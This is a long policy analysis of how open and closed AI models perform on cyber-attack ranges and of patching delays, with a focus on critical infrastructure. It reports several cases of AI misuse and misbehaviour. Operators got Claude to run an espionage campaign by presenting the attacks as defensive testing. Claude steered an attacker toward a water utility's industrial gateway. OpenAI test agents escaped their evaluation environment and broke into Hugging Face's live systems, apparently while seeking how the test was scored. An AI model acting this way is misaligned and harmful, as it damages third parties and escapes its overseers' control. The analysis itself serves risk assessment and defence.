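AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and it matched the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier that was not at the frontier for hacking. AISI could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked the skill for the next step or because they could not keep following a long plan. A skilled attacker could more easily make up for the second weakness by stepping in when the model strays from the plan.

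In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. The two best closed models finished it in six and seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3 completed none of ExploitBench's exploits, so a model evidently doesn't need to write advanced browser exploits to take over a weakly defended network. The human attackers at Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare didn't need to write them either.

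Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be below 1% or above 40%. A small gain in reliability at each step could also raise a model's success rate a lot. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to get through each one 93.1% of the time to finish one run in ten, and 98.9% of the time to finish seven in ten. Real steps vary a lot in difficulty, as GLM-5.2's stall suggests, so this calculation is only a rough guide to how quickly open models could catch up.

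Failed attempts also cost little. AISI put the cost of a full run at about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for either version of Opus.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench has 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model must choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when an approach fails. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. GLM-5.2 solved none, and Kimi K3 was the first open model Irregular had seen solve one.

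GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each. Pogorelec reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. GLM-5.3 got from one application into internal services, worked across several machines and repaired its own tools when they broke. It refused none of the tasks. But "at least once" could mean one success in many attempts, and the model never finished the other ten scenarios.

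Kimi K3 did worse on Irregular's hardest tests, in which models must find new flaws in real targets and prove that an attacker could use them. It made progress but completed none of them.

### What the best closed models can do

Closed models' results give some idea of what open models may do next. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished the institute's industrial-control range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had finished it before. The industrial attack was harder for this version than The Last Ones, which it finished in six of ten attempts.

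AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those closed OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the test.

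The Astra models were given only an objective and had to devise their own methods. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that they formed hypotheses about the network's defences, ran experiments and wrote new tools. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

GLM-5.3 would probably fail on Zero Energy, since it is well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at building exploits and even Sol made no progress. Open models may soon do better. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and if the seven-month lag that AISI measured on ranges holds, an open equivalent would arrive in about April 2027. It could come sooner, since Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones only about three months after AISI reported the first completion, by Mythos Preview, in April 2026. However, Kimi K3 succeeded much less often than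 the best closed models, so an open model's first success can come well before it has caught up.

### What the ranges leave out

The ranges differ from real networks in ways that affect the results in both directions.

| Feature of the tests | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The Last Ones gives the model access to the network | Overstates the danger, because the model skips the first stages |
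| No human defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms | Overstates it, especially for a well-staffed target |
| The Last Ones has a planted route to the goal | Overstates it, because a real network may have no such route |
| No unfamiliar or one-off industrial equipment | Overstates it for utilities |
| Small, tidy networks | Could go either way, since large networks are harder to map but have more neglected machines |
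| Limited tokens and simple tools | Understates it, because models often improve with more of both |
| No human help | Understates it, because an expert could rescue a stalled attack |
| One fixed target | Understates it, because a real attacker can try many networks and pick the weakest |

The lack of defenders probably matters most. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the models it tested were far from reliable at complete attacks and left warning signals when defences were present. Both findings predate GLM-5.3 and the Astra models, so they may be out of date.

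The Astra models got past the automated protection on Zero Energy's machines, but nobody was there to respond to an alarm. Zorz lists other things that made the range easier than AISI intended, including a Windows protection that AISI had to turn off and a router error that let the models skip part of the route. The network also had no cloud services, which most organisations now use.

The lack of defenders distorts the result more for some targets than for others. Fifteen hours is plenty of time for a large power company's security team to notice an intruder and disconnect the affected machines. A small water utility may have nobody watching over a weekend, in which case a range without defenders is fairly realistic.

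### Operational technology as an obstacle

Reaching industrial equipment can be easy. US agencies have tracked a group, probably linked to Iran, that has connected to exposed controllers at American water and energy sites since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) explains that the group didn't need an exploit. The intruders copied project files and changed the readings on operators' screens.

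Causing lasting damage is harder. *PLCBench* (2026) tests AI agents on real programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machines. It gives three reasons why a valid command might achieve little. The command may not affect the physical process, the controller's own program may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to keep the process in a harmful state. An attacker therefore has to understand the plant as well as the computers.

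Two attacks on Israeli targets show the difference engineering knowledge makes. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration changed a few settings and destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. ZionSiphon, a program aimed at water treatment plants, had a coding error that made it delete itself before it did anything, and the function meant to change how a plant ran only added text to a file. Help Net Security argues that physical attacks have stayed rare because many attackers who want to carry them out lack this knowledge.

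AI could weaken that obstacle because general-purpose models know a lot about engineering. There is already some evidence of AI skill with industrial systems. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report that an AI agent they built ranked in the top ten of more than 1,000 teams in a 48-hour industrial security contest. However, the contest covered malware analysis, network forensics and reverse engineering, which are closer to investigating an attack than to keeping a pump station out of action.

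Mythos Preview's three successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence because the model completed an attack from start to finish. But a simulated plant may leave out things found in a real one, such as thirty-year-old controllers, undocumented repairs and staff who can switch to manual operation.

### Real intrusions

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed the first large case, an espionage campaign that AI had run almost entirely and that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes how the operators built their own control software around a commercial coding agent and got the model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as defensive testing. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude, a closed model. The campaign showed that a model could do most of the work of breaking into real organisations. But its goal was to steal information, so it isn't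 evidence that the model could have caused lasting disruption.

An intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, is more relevant to critical infrastructure, but the models the attacker used, Claude and OpenAI's GPT, were closed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* dates the intrusion to January 2026, during a wider campaign against Mexican government bodies. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines those that concerned the utility.

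Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the attacker and refined it during the intrusion. The attacker had been looking for data to steal, but Claude identified a gateway to the industrial systems as a valuable target. The attempt to get through the gateway failed because the utility's passwords were strong enough. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw the systems behind it.

Help Net Security reasonably calls the attack worthless but takes the model's role in finding the gateway seriously. The model gave the attacker some of the industrial knowledge that ZionSiphon's makers lacked, though recognising a gateway takes far less knowledge than disabling a waterworks. An ordinary defence that any utility can afford also stopped the attempt.

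In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents, which also ran on closed models, went further without an attacker directing them. During a hacking evaluation, they found new vulnerabilities, escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that they seemed to be looking mainly for information on how OpenAI scored the test.

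The Hugging Face break-in is the strongest evidence that success on cyber ranges can carry over to real networks. It is weaker evidence about infrastructure, because Hugging Face has no industrial equipment, such as pumps or turbines, to damage. An attacker with an open model would also have to pay for the computing to run hundreds of agents. Booz Allen Hamilton mentions reports that suspected Chinese attackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August, but those reports don't concern utilities.

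These cases don't show that attackers avoid open models. When an attacker uses an open model, investigators have no developer's records to search, though they can still find traces of the model on the attacker's machines, as Gambit did with closed models in Mexico. All three well-documented cases also began before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on August 28. Until then, attackers who wanted the best available model had more reason to choose a closed one.

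### Who could cross the threshold only with a model's help?

Novices could gain the most from a model because they can do the least alone, but they depend on it to finish the attack, since they don't know what to do when it stalls. With Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, a novice might sometimes take over a small company's network. That could be a disaster for the company and still cause far less than $500 million in damage. A novice with an open model as good as Astra would be much more dangerous, and the next few releases could change the answer more for novices than for any other group.

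Criminal gangs already know how to get into networks and make money from attacks. NCSC considers it highly likely that the spread of AI hacking tools will let more state and non-state attackers break into networks. NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 mainly by improving existing methods, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. The gang behind the Change Healthcare attack passed SB 1047's threshold with no known help from AI. A model would matter more to a less capable gang, either by helping it take over one very important company or by letting it attack many smaller ones.

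Attacking many smaller targets would require little spending on computing but would be difficult in other ways. At CISA's higher median cost per incident, a gang would need about 300 successful attacks to reach the threshold. If one attempt in ten succeeded, as with Kimi K3, and each cost $46, as with GLM-5.2, the 3,000 attempts would cost about $140,000. But the gang would also need a way into 3,000 critical infrastructure networks, and defenders would start to warn one another long before it had finished. If real defences cut its success rate to one in a thousand, it would need 300,000 networks and would probably run out of suitable targets.

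The most capable states have little need for an open model. The NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own hacking models and, according to ITPro, expected everyone else to use off-the-shelf ones. Neither NotPetya nor the blackouts in Ukraine, which US prosecutors blame on a Russian unit, required an open model. An open model might save such a state time, but causing the same harm without one would not be significantly more difficult.

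Less capable states and politically motivated groups are more worrying because, unlike most criminals, they may want to destroy equipment even if nobody pays them. ZionSiphon's makers had that aim and could write software that spread by USB stick, but not the part that would have harmed a water plant. A group like that is the most likely to succeed with an open model that could fill in the missing knowledge, but fail without one. A skilled but second-rank criminal gang is probably the next most likely.

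The evidence for both groups is indirect so far. In Monterrey, a model pointed an attacker towards industrial equipment, and on Cooling Tower, a closed model completed a simulated industrial attack. Neither case shows how much a person with moderate skills gains from an open model against a defended utility. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure help to human attackers on Zero Energy either. Meta's 2024 trial used a far weaker model and had no industrial targets. A developer would learn much more about this threshold from a similar trial with GLM-5.3 and a realistic copy of a utility's network than from another autonomous run on an undefended office network.

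## Does patching close the holes before attackers use them?

Patches often arrive too late, especially on the equipment that runs critical infrastructure. In October 2026, researchers showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks within two days. Organisations have recently taken a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and some industrial equipment will never get a patch.

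### The race between patch and exploit

One argument for publishing a capable model is that the risk will fade by itself. Once a machine has the fix for a flaw, no copy of the model can exploit that flaw on it. In *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, Lee (2026) makes the optimistic part of this argument, that AI is uncovering decades of old coding mistakes and software slowly improves as each one is patched.

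Whether the fix comes in time depends on a race. Call the moment a fix becomes visible to the public day zero. Let $T_{\text{install}}$ be the day the owner installs it and $T_{\text{exploit}}$ the day an attacker has a working exploit. The exposure window is

$$W = T_{\text{install}} - T_{\text{exploit}}$$

If $W$ is negative, the patch is installed before the exploit is ready, and the attacker gets nothing from that machine. If the attacker had an exploit before the patch came out, $T_{\text{exploit}}$ is negative, and the window is longer than the installation delay. At the PumpDesk utility, the next maintenance night was ten weeks after the patch came out. An attacker who needed four weeks to build the exploit would have had six weeks to use it, and one with a model that could build it in two days would have had nearly ten.

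Defenders used to have a fair chance of patching a flaw before attackers exploited it, because scarce experts needed weeks to work backwards from a patch to an exploit. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and that 16 of the 25 flaws in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant took a month or more to exploit. An organisation that always patched within a month would have fixed most of those 25 flaws before attackers exploited them.

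### GLM-5.3 against Firefox

Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so fixes appear in the source code before users receive them in an update. Mozilla labels these fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker used to need an expert to identify them.

In a study for Epoch AI, Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could replace that expert. For each version of Firefox, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and only the information public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that the version did not yet include, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. The model had to work out which changes fixed security flaws, choose which flaws to use, and build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer.

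It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The victim only had to open the page. Besides files, an attacker could have taken saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. A stolen login can be the first step of a much larger attack, as it was at Change Healthcare.

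The $1,000 excludes startup costs. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment, or over $16,000 per version. A gang starting from nothing would also have to pay some of this, but only once.

On the most recent versions, the public fixes gave the model only limited control of the browser, and it reached the files through the unpublished flaw mentioned earlier. KIberblick reports that GLM-5.3 found that flaw again by itself in every attempt. The experiment therefore measured the model's skill at finding new flaws as well as the danger of the patch gap. Mozilla fixed the flaw on October 27 in Firefox 159.0, which should make similar attacks harder and may end the model's perfect record.

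The failure against Chrome, after about $100,000 of computing, matters at least as much as this success, because Chrome has several times as many users. A stronger open model might still succeed against Chrome.

Neither Z.ai's own service nor any other company hosting GLM-5.3 blocked the experiment. The researchers had called it a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. In this case, keeping the weights private while selling loosely monitored access would not have stopped them.

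The six successes also show a weakness in the idea that patching makes the risk temporary. Mozilla released a new version about once a week. If each release closed the previous hole, but an attack on the new version was ready half a day to two days later, someone who installed each release the day it came out would still have been exposed for five to six and a half days of every week.

Closed models can work even faster. Xiao and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave Mythos Preview 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine. It built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla had taken a median of 19 days to release the fixes to users. The task was easier than Epoch AI's because the model received each fix directly and attacked the engine without the rest of the browser.

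### How quickly real attackers move

Attackers were already getting faster before open models had these capabilities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's analysts put the average time from a flaw's patch to its exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

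*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation in the third quarter of 2026, with 71% of the exploitation it tracked starting within a week. Rapid7 counted from public disclosure, while Google counted from the release of a patch, and the two companies tracked different flaws, so the Rapid7 average doesn't mean that attackers slowed down after 2025. An average can also mislead, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it below zero.

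CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws. Attackers first used 36% of them within a day of publication, 27% after two to seven days and 22% after eight to 30 days. An organisation that takes a month to patch is therefore too late for about 85% of these flaws. One that takes a week is too late for 63%, and one that takes a day is too late for 36%.

These figures describe the first attack anywhere, which may be months before anyone attacks a particular water utility. They also leave out the flaws that nobody exploited. Rapid7 counted only 43 newly exploited serious flaws in the quarter. AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked, and the company's Christiaan Beek said that the explosion in AI-driven discovery had not led to a matching rise in exploitation. Most of the speed-up since 2018 must have other causes.

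Making exploits easier to write could do more to increase the number of flaws attackers use than to speed up attacks on the few they already choose. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* that among exploited flaws with public demonstration code, attackers used 91% within 48 hours. A capable model can write such code for flaws that no expert has bothered with. Xiao and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on 21 Windows flaws, 14 of which Microsoft had rated as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. The model crashed Windows with 13 of those 14, and used one of the "unlikely" ones to take full control. Defenders who rely on such ratings to decide which patches can wait may be making a mistake.

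### How slowly organisations install fixes

Organisations took longer to install patches in 2025. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers the year to October 2025, found that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. It also found that organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38%.

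Other measurements range from nine days to nearly three months, probably because they count different things. The security company Qualys, which supplied data to Verizon, found a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. But *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of cases were still open four weeks after CISA listed the flaw, and 9% had no prospect of closing soon. Moody's put the median at 87 days for flaws under attack and 107 for others, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026). For the safety of a whole network, 43 days is a better guide than nine, because one unpatched computer was enough for NotPetya to get in.

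Qualys attributes the slowdown to workload. The cases it tracked grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median repair time hardly changed. Verizon suggests there may be a "speed of light" for patching, a limit no process can beat if people must review and approve every change. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the backlog is real. AI is likely to add to it. Microsoft broke its own record for the number of security updates in three consecutive monthly releases in 2026.

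CISA (2026) responded in June by ordering federal agencies to fix the riskiest flaws quickly and let others wait. CyberScoop reported that at one large agency, only 1% of flaws fell under the new three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Three days is realistic for so few flaws. But the deadline only helps if the agency knows which flaws attackers will use, and that is harder to predict when a model can exploit flaws considered unlikely targets.

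### The window for different systems

The table compares an attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit, which was common in 2020, with one who needs two days, the limit in the Firefox experiment. The 11-day figure for an office PC comes from Xiao and colleagues, who note that Microsoft's managed update service forces a restart on day 11. The yearly shutdown is an illustration, because published data on industrial equipment rarely include the patching delay in days.

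| System | Fix installed after | Exposed if the exploit takes 30 days | Exposed if it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser with weekly updates | 7 days | 0 days | 5 days |
| Office PC with managed updates | 11 days | 0 days | 9 days |
| Company server | 43 days | 13 days | 41 days |
| PumpDesk at the water utility | 70 days | 40 days | 68 days |
| Industrial controller, patched at a yearly shutdown | 365 days | 335 days | 363 days |
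| Equipment that nobody can update | Never | No end | No end |

Cutting the exploit time from 30 days to two adds at most 28 days to any window. This creates a danger for the browser and the office PC that hardly existed before, but it makes the controller's window only about 8% longer, because an attacker who needed 30 days to develop the exploit already had most of a year to use it.

This weakens the case that a new open model endangers slowly patched equipment by helping attackers build exploits before the patch is installed, since patching never protected that equipment much. The model can still make those 363 days more dangerous. In the past, only a few experts could build the exploit, and they had little reason to bother with most flaws. If anyone with $1,000 can build it, more attackers will be able to strike during those days. However, Ament and colleagues tested only browsers, so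 two days is a guess for industrial equipment.

### Why critical infrastructure patches slowly

Many industrial machines have to keep running. Xiao and colleagues note that control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, guaranteed operating hours, or built-in software that only the vendor can change. A utility that restarts a pump controller at the wrong moment to install a patch can itself cut off the water supply.

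Certification causes further delay. A regulator or manufacturer may approve a medical scanner only with a particular set of software, so the hospital can't install an update as soon as it appears. Other machines run software its maker no longer supports. Lee, who works for Cisco's security research group Talos, gives the example of the UK's National Health Service, where computers running Windows XP contributed to the damage from WannaCry.

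Sometimes no patch is available. Dragos' *Launched*, which summarises the company's yearly review of industrial security, found no patch or other remedy in about a quarter of the advisories it studied. In several cases, Dragos told vendors about flaws already under attack and then waited more than 90 days for them to warn the public.

Slow patching is also partly a sensible choice. Dragos judged that only about 3% of industrial flaws needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% were not worth fixing. Many flaws in a controller let an attacker do little that its ordinary commands don't already allow. But attackers were exploiting only 4% of the flaws, and if AI raises that share a great deal, fewer flaws can safely wait.

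### Protecting machines without a patch

A utility can often protect an old controller by making it hard to reach. Industrial machines usually communicate with only a few others, so Lee recommends putting them on a separate network that accepts connections only from approved devices. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* argues that utilities should take limiting access more seriously than faster patching, because they control which machines face the internet but can't control how quickly attackers work. It cites a count of 134,000 industrial hosts reachable from the internet. Taking a host off the internet protects it even against flaws that nobody has found yet.

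Separation between office and industrial networks often fails in practice. Dragos found it was poor in 81% of its assessments. Lee warns that even a complete disconnection tends not to last, because staff and contractors add temporary links to move data or make repairs and then leave them in place. Attackers can also come in through approved remote-access systems, and stolen logins for these systems played a part in 73% of the industrial incidents Dragos has investigated.

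A firewall in front of the machine can also stop known attacks from reaching it, which security companies call virtual patching. This doesn't require a restart or a new certificate. But the firewall has to recognise the attack, so it is much less reliable against a new flaw or an unusual way of exploiting an old one. Cisco sells such firewalls, though Lee still considers a real patch the best option.

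### Faster releases and private fixes

For software that can update, the installation delay has two parts:

$$T_{\text{install}} = T_{\text{release}} + T_{\text{rollout}}$$

After a fix becomes visible, there is a delay until the update comes out and another until the owner installs it. Firefox and Chrome now both release updates weekly, which shortens the first delay. Daily updates would come out before an attacker who needs two days could finish, but they would still leave owners exposed to GLM-5.3's fastest attack for half a day.

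Developers could cut the first part to almost nothing by keeping each fix private until the update is ready. Ament and colleagues recommend this, and advise against publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. This would be awkward for open-source projects, whose volunteers review each other's work in public. The secrecy also has to end at some point. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, will publish details 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists, and plans to cut this to 30 days in 2028, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). The deadline puts pressure on slow companies, but if they miss it, attackers learn of a flaw that has no fix yet.

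Keeping a fix private until its release doesn't protect computers that haven't yet installed the update. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, but an attacker can compare the program before and after an update to find what changed. Mythos Preview did this with the 21 Windows flaws and built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary account full control of the computer, for about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues estimate that it would have finished all eight before any computer on Microsoft's managed service had received the update. Nobody at Epoch AI has tried this with an open model, though Ament and colleagues expect the threat to grow.

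### Where patching is enough

The argument that patching makes the risk temporary is strongest for browsers and office computers that update themselves. Their owners are exposed to each flaw for days, and developers can shorten that time. Even so, their protection depends on new flaws becoming rarer or harder to exploit, since weekly updates did not stop GLM-5.3 from attacking six consecutive versions of Firefox. Phones and home routers stay exposed longer because their updates often take weeks or months.

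On company servers, patching closes the holes in time only where the owner can identify the most dangerous flaws and fix them within about three days. Most organisations take far longer. Patching also does not stop an attacker with a stolen login. Attackers got in through exploits in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's data, so even instant patching would leave most of the other routes open.

The argument that patching closes holes before attackers use them fails for industrial controllers and medical devices that go months or years without an update. Good separation from other networks and the difficulty of causing physical damage protect these devices far better than patches do. But an attacker usually has to get through office computers first, so a utility that patches those quickly can stop some attacks before they reach a controller it can't patch.

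## Do defenders gain more than attackers from the same models?

A model that helps attackers can also help defenders find flaws and write patches. So far, defenders have gained the most where a well-staffed company fixes its own software. In open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, AI has found flaws much faster than people have fixed them. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to such projects and knew of fixes for 629.

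### What favours defenders

The company that makes PumpDesk can run a model over each new version before selling it, when attackers don't yet have a copy to search. Real developers can come close to this. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes five exploitable flaws that OpenAI's researchers found in Chrome's V8 engine. Three were fixed within days of entering the code.

One fix can also protect a lot of people. Once a programmer restores PumpDesk's missing login check, the update protects every utility that installs it, while an attacker has to break into each utility separately.

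Owners also know more about their systems than outsiders do. Cornelißen cites a test in which the same model triggered 3.45% of known flaws with the least context and 17.12% with the most. Cornelißen argues that a defender's list of services, software versions and network connections would help in the same way. The extra context in the test was mostly about the flaw itself, so it is only loosely comparable to such a list. But defenders do use this kind of inside knowledge. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman describes how the company uses models to continuously search its own systems for bad settings and accounts with too many privileges.

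Defenders briefly had another advantage. In March 2026, Digital Watch's *Anthropic and Mozilla collaborate to uncover critical Firefox vulnerabilities* reported that Claude was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. That advantage ended in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which could build complete exploits. In August the same capability became available in an open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

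### One unfixed flaw

A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that breaks nothing else, test it and release it. An attacker can skip these steps and ignore any flaw that looks difficult.

Suppose defenders have fixed a share $p$ of the flaws that an attacker could find in a program, and the attacker finds $k$ of them independently. The attacker comes away with nothing only if defenders have fixed all $k$, so the chance of having at least one that still works is

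$$1 - p^{k}$$

| Share fixed | Attacker finds 1 | Attacker finds 5 | Attacker finds 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 41% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |

If defenders fix 90% of the flaws, an attacker who finds five has a 41% chance that at least one is unfixed. If they fix 99%, the chance falls to 5%. If a new model then lets the attacker find 50 flaws instead of five, the chance rises to 39%, and defenders have to cut the unfixed share by another factor of ten to bring it back to 5%.

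Defenders have better odds when an attack needs several flaws. The PumpDesk stranger needs one in each of three parts of the utility's systems. If defenders have fixed 90% of the flaws in each part and the stranger finds five in each, the chance that at least one still works in every part is about 7%. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance is about one in 8,500. Layers of protection therefore help a lot, although a stolen password can replace a flaw, and an attacker who fails at one utility can try the next.

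### When both sides use the same model

The share $p$ depends on whether defenders have found the attacker's flaws and on whether they have fixed them. Let $c$ be the share of the attacker's finds that defenders have also found, and $f$ the share of those that they have fixed. Then

$$p = c \times f$$

If the attacker and defenders use the same model, it will tend to find the same mistakes for both, so $c$, the share of the attacker's finds that defenders also find, should be high. This helps defenders who fix what they find. If they have fixed 95% of their finds ($f$ = 95%), raising $c$ from 20% to 90% cuts the chance that a given flaw found by the attacker still works from 81% to about 15%. But if they have fixed only 12%, roughly Anthropic's figure for the flaws it has reported to open-source projects, that chance is 88% even when $c$ is 100%.

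When attackers and defenders use the same model, the flaws an attacker finds in a company's software are also more likely to be either all fixed or all open. Suppose nine in ten software companies have run the model and fixed everything it found, and the rest have done nothing. An attacker who picks a company at random and finds five flaws with that model has a 10% chance that at least one still works. If each flaw independently had a 10% chance of being open, that figure would be 41%. In practice, the attacker will look for a company that hasn't fixed its flaws rather than pick one at random.

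None of this works perfectly, even when attackers and defenders use the same model, because a model's output varies from run to run and an attacker may spend more on computing or build better tools around it.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Research from before these models suggested that there was little overlap between the flaws different people found. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of more than 200 zero-day exploits and found that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws in a year. The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records for browsers and other common software and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered each year. The flaws in a private stock are probably harder to find, which would explain part of the difference.

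People who search with AI seem to find the same flaws as each other much more often. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, Lang (2026) wrote that several independent groups were reporting the same flaw to his team at Red Hat during the embargo, the period when a flaw stays secret while maintainers prepare a fix. He advised treating any flaw a language model has found as already public. In the same discussion, Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of three widely used address-lookup servers who seemed to agree.

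Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that when OpenAI announced hundreds of Linux flaws in November, a third of them were already under public discussion. OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently flagged code matching four of six flaws that dnsmasq, a small networking program, fixed in one release. Anthropic lists two of those four among the flaws its own models found.

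OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during safety tests, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. OpenAI reports that five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. Their attacks presumably depended on that flaw, so one patch would have stopped all five.

These cases suggest that $c$ has risen well above the 2017 estimates, at least for popular software. They don't provide a measured rate, because maintainers see only reported flaws, and an attacker who finds an unusual one keeps quiet about it.

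High overlap makes an unfixed flaw more dangerous, because an attacker is likely to find it too, and makes long embargoes harder to justify. In the mailing list discussion, ROI AI (2026) suggested using duplicates to decide what to fix first.

Even a heavily searched program like Firefox can be far from 99%. Mozilla released 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Months later, GLM-5.3 still found the new flaw it used in Epoch AI's attacks. In November, Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reported that OpenAI's newest security model had found 81 more flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Some of these flaws may be in code that Mozilla added after April, but Firefox clearly still had flaws left to find.

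### Flaws found and flaws fixed

An early test of automatic patching went well. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Working without human help, the competing systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. But the patches only had to satisfy the contest's judges, and no maintainer had to review them, release them and take responsibility for them.

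The programmes that followed have found far more flaws, but most have reported much less progress in fixing them. A dash in the table marks a number missing from these sources.

| Programme | Found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's contest, planted flaws | 54 | — | 43 |
| Mozilla with Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 | 271 | Mozilla's own code | 271 |
| Glasswing partners, by May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious flaws | Mostly their own code | — |
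| Anthropic's open-source scan, by November 2026 | 37,966 candidates | 5,087 | 629 |
| Z.ai's scan, by August 2026 | 2,436 | — | — |
| OpenAI's Linux scan, November 2026 | 948 with working exploits | 304 | — |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox, November 2026 | 81 | 81 | Under way |

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, is the largest of these. In its first weeks, about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, mostly in their own software. Several told Anthropic they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic has since invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

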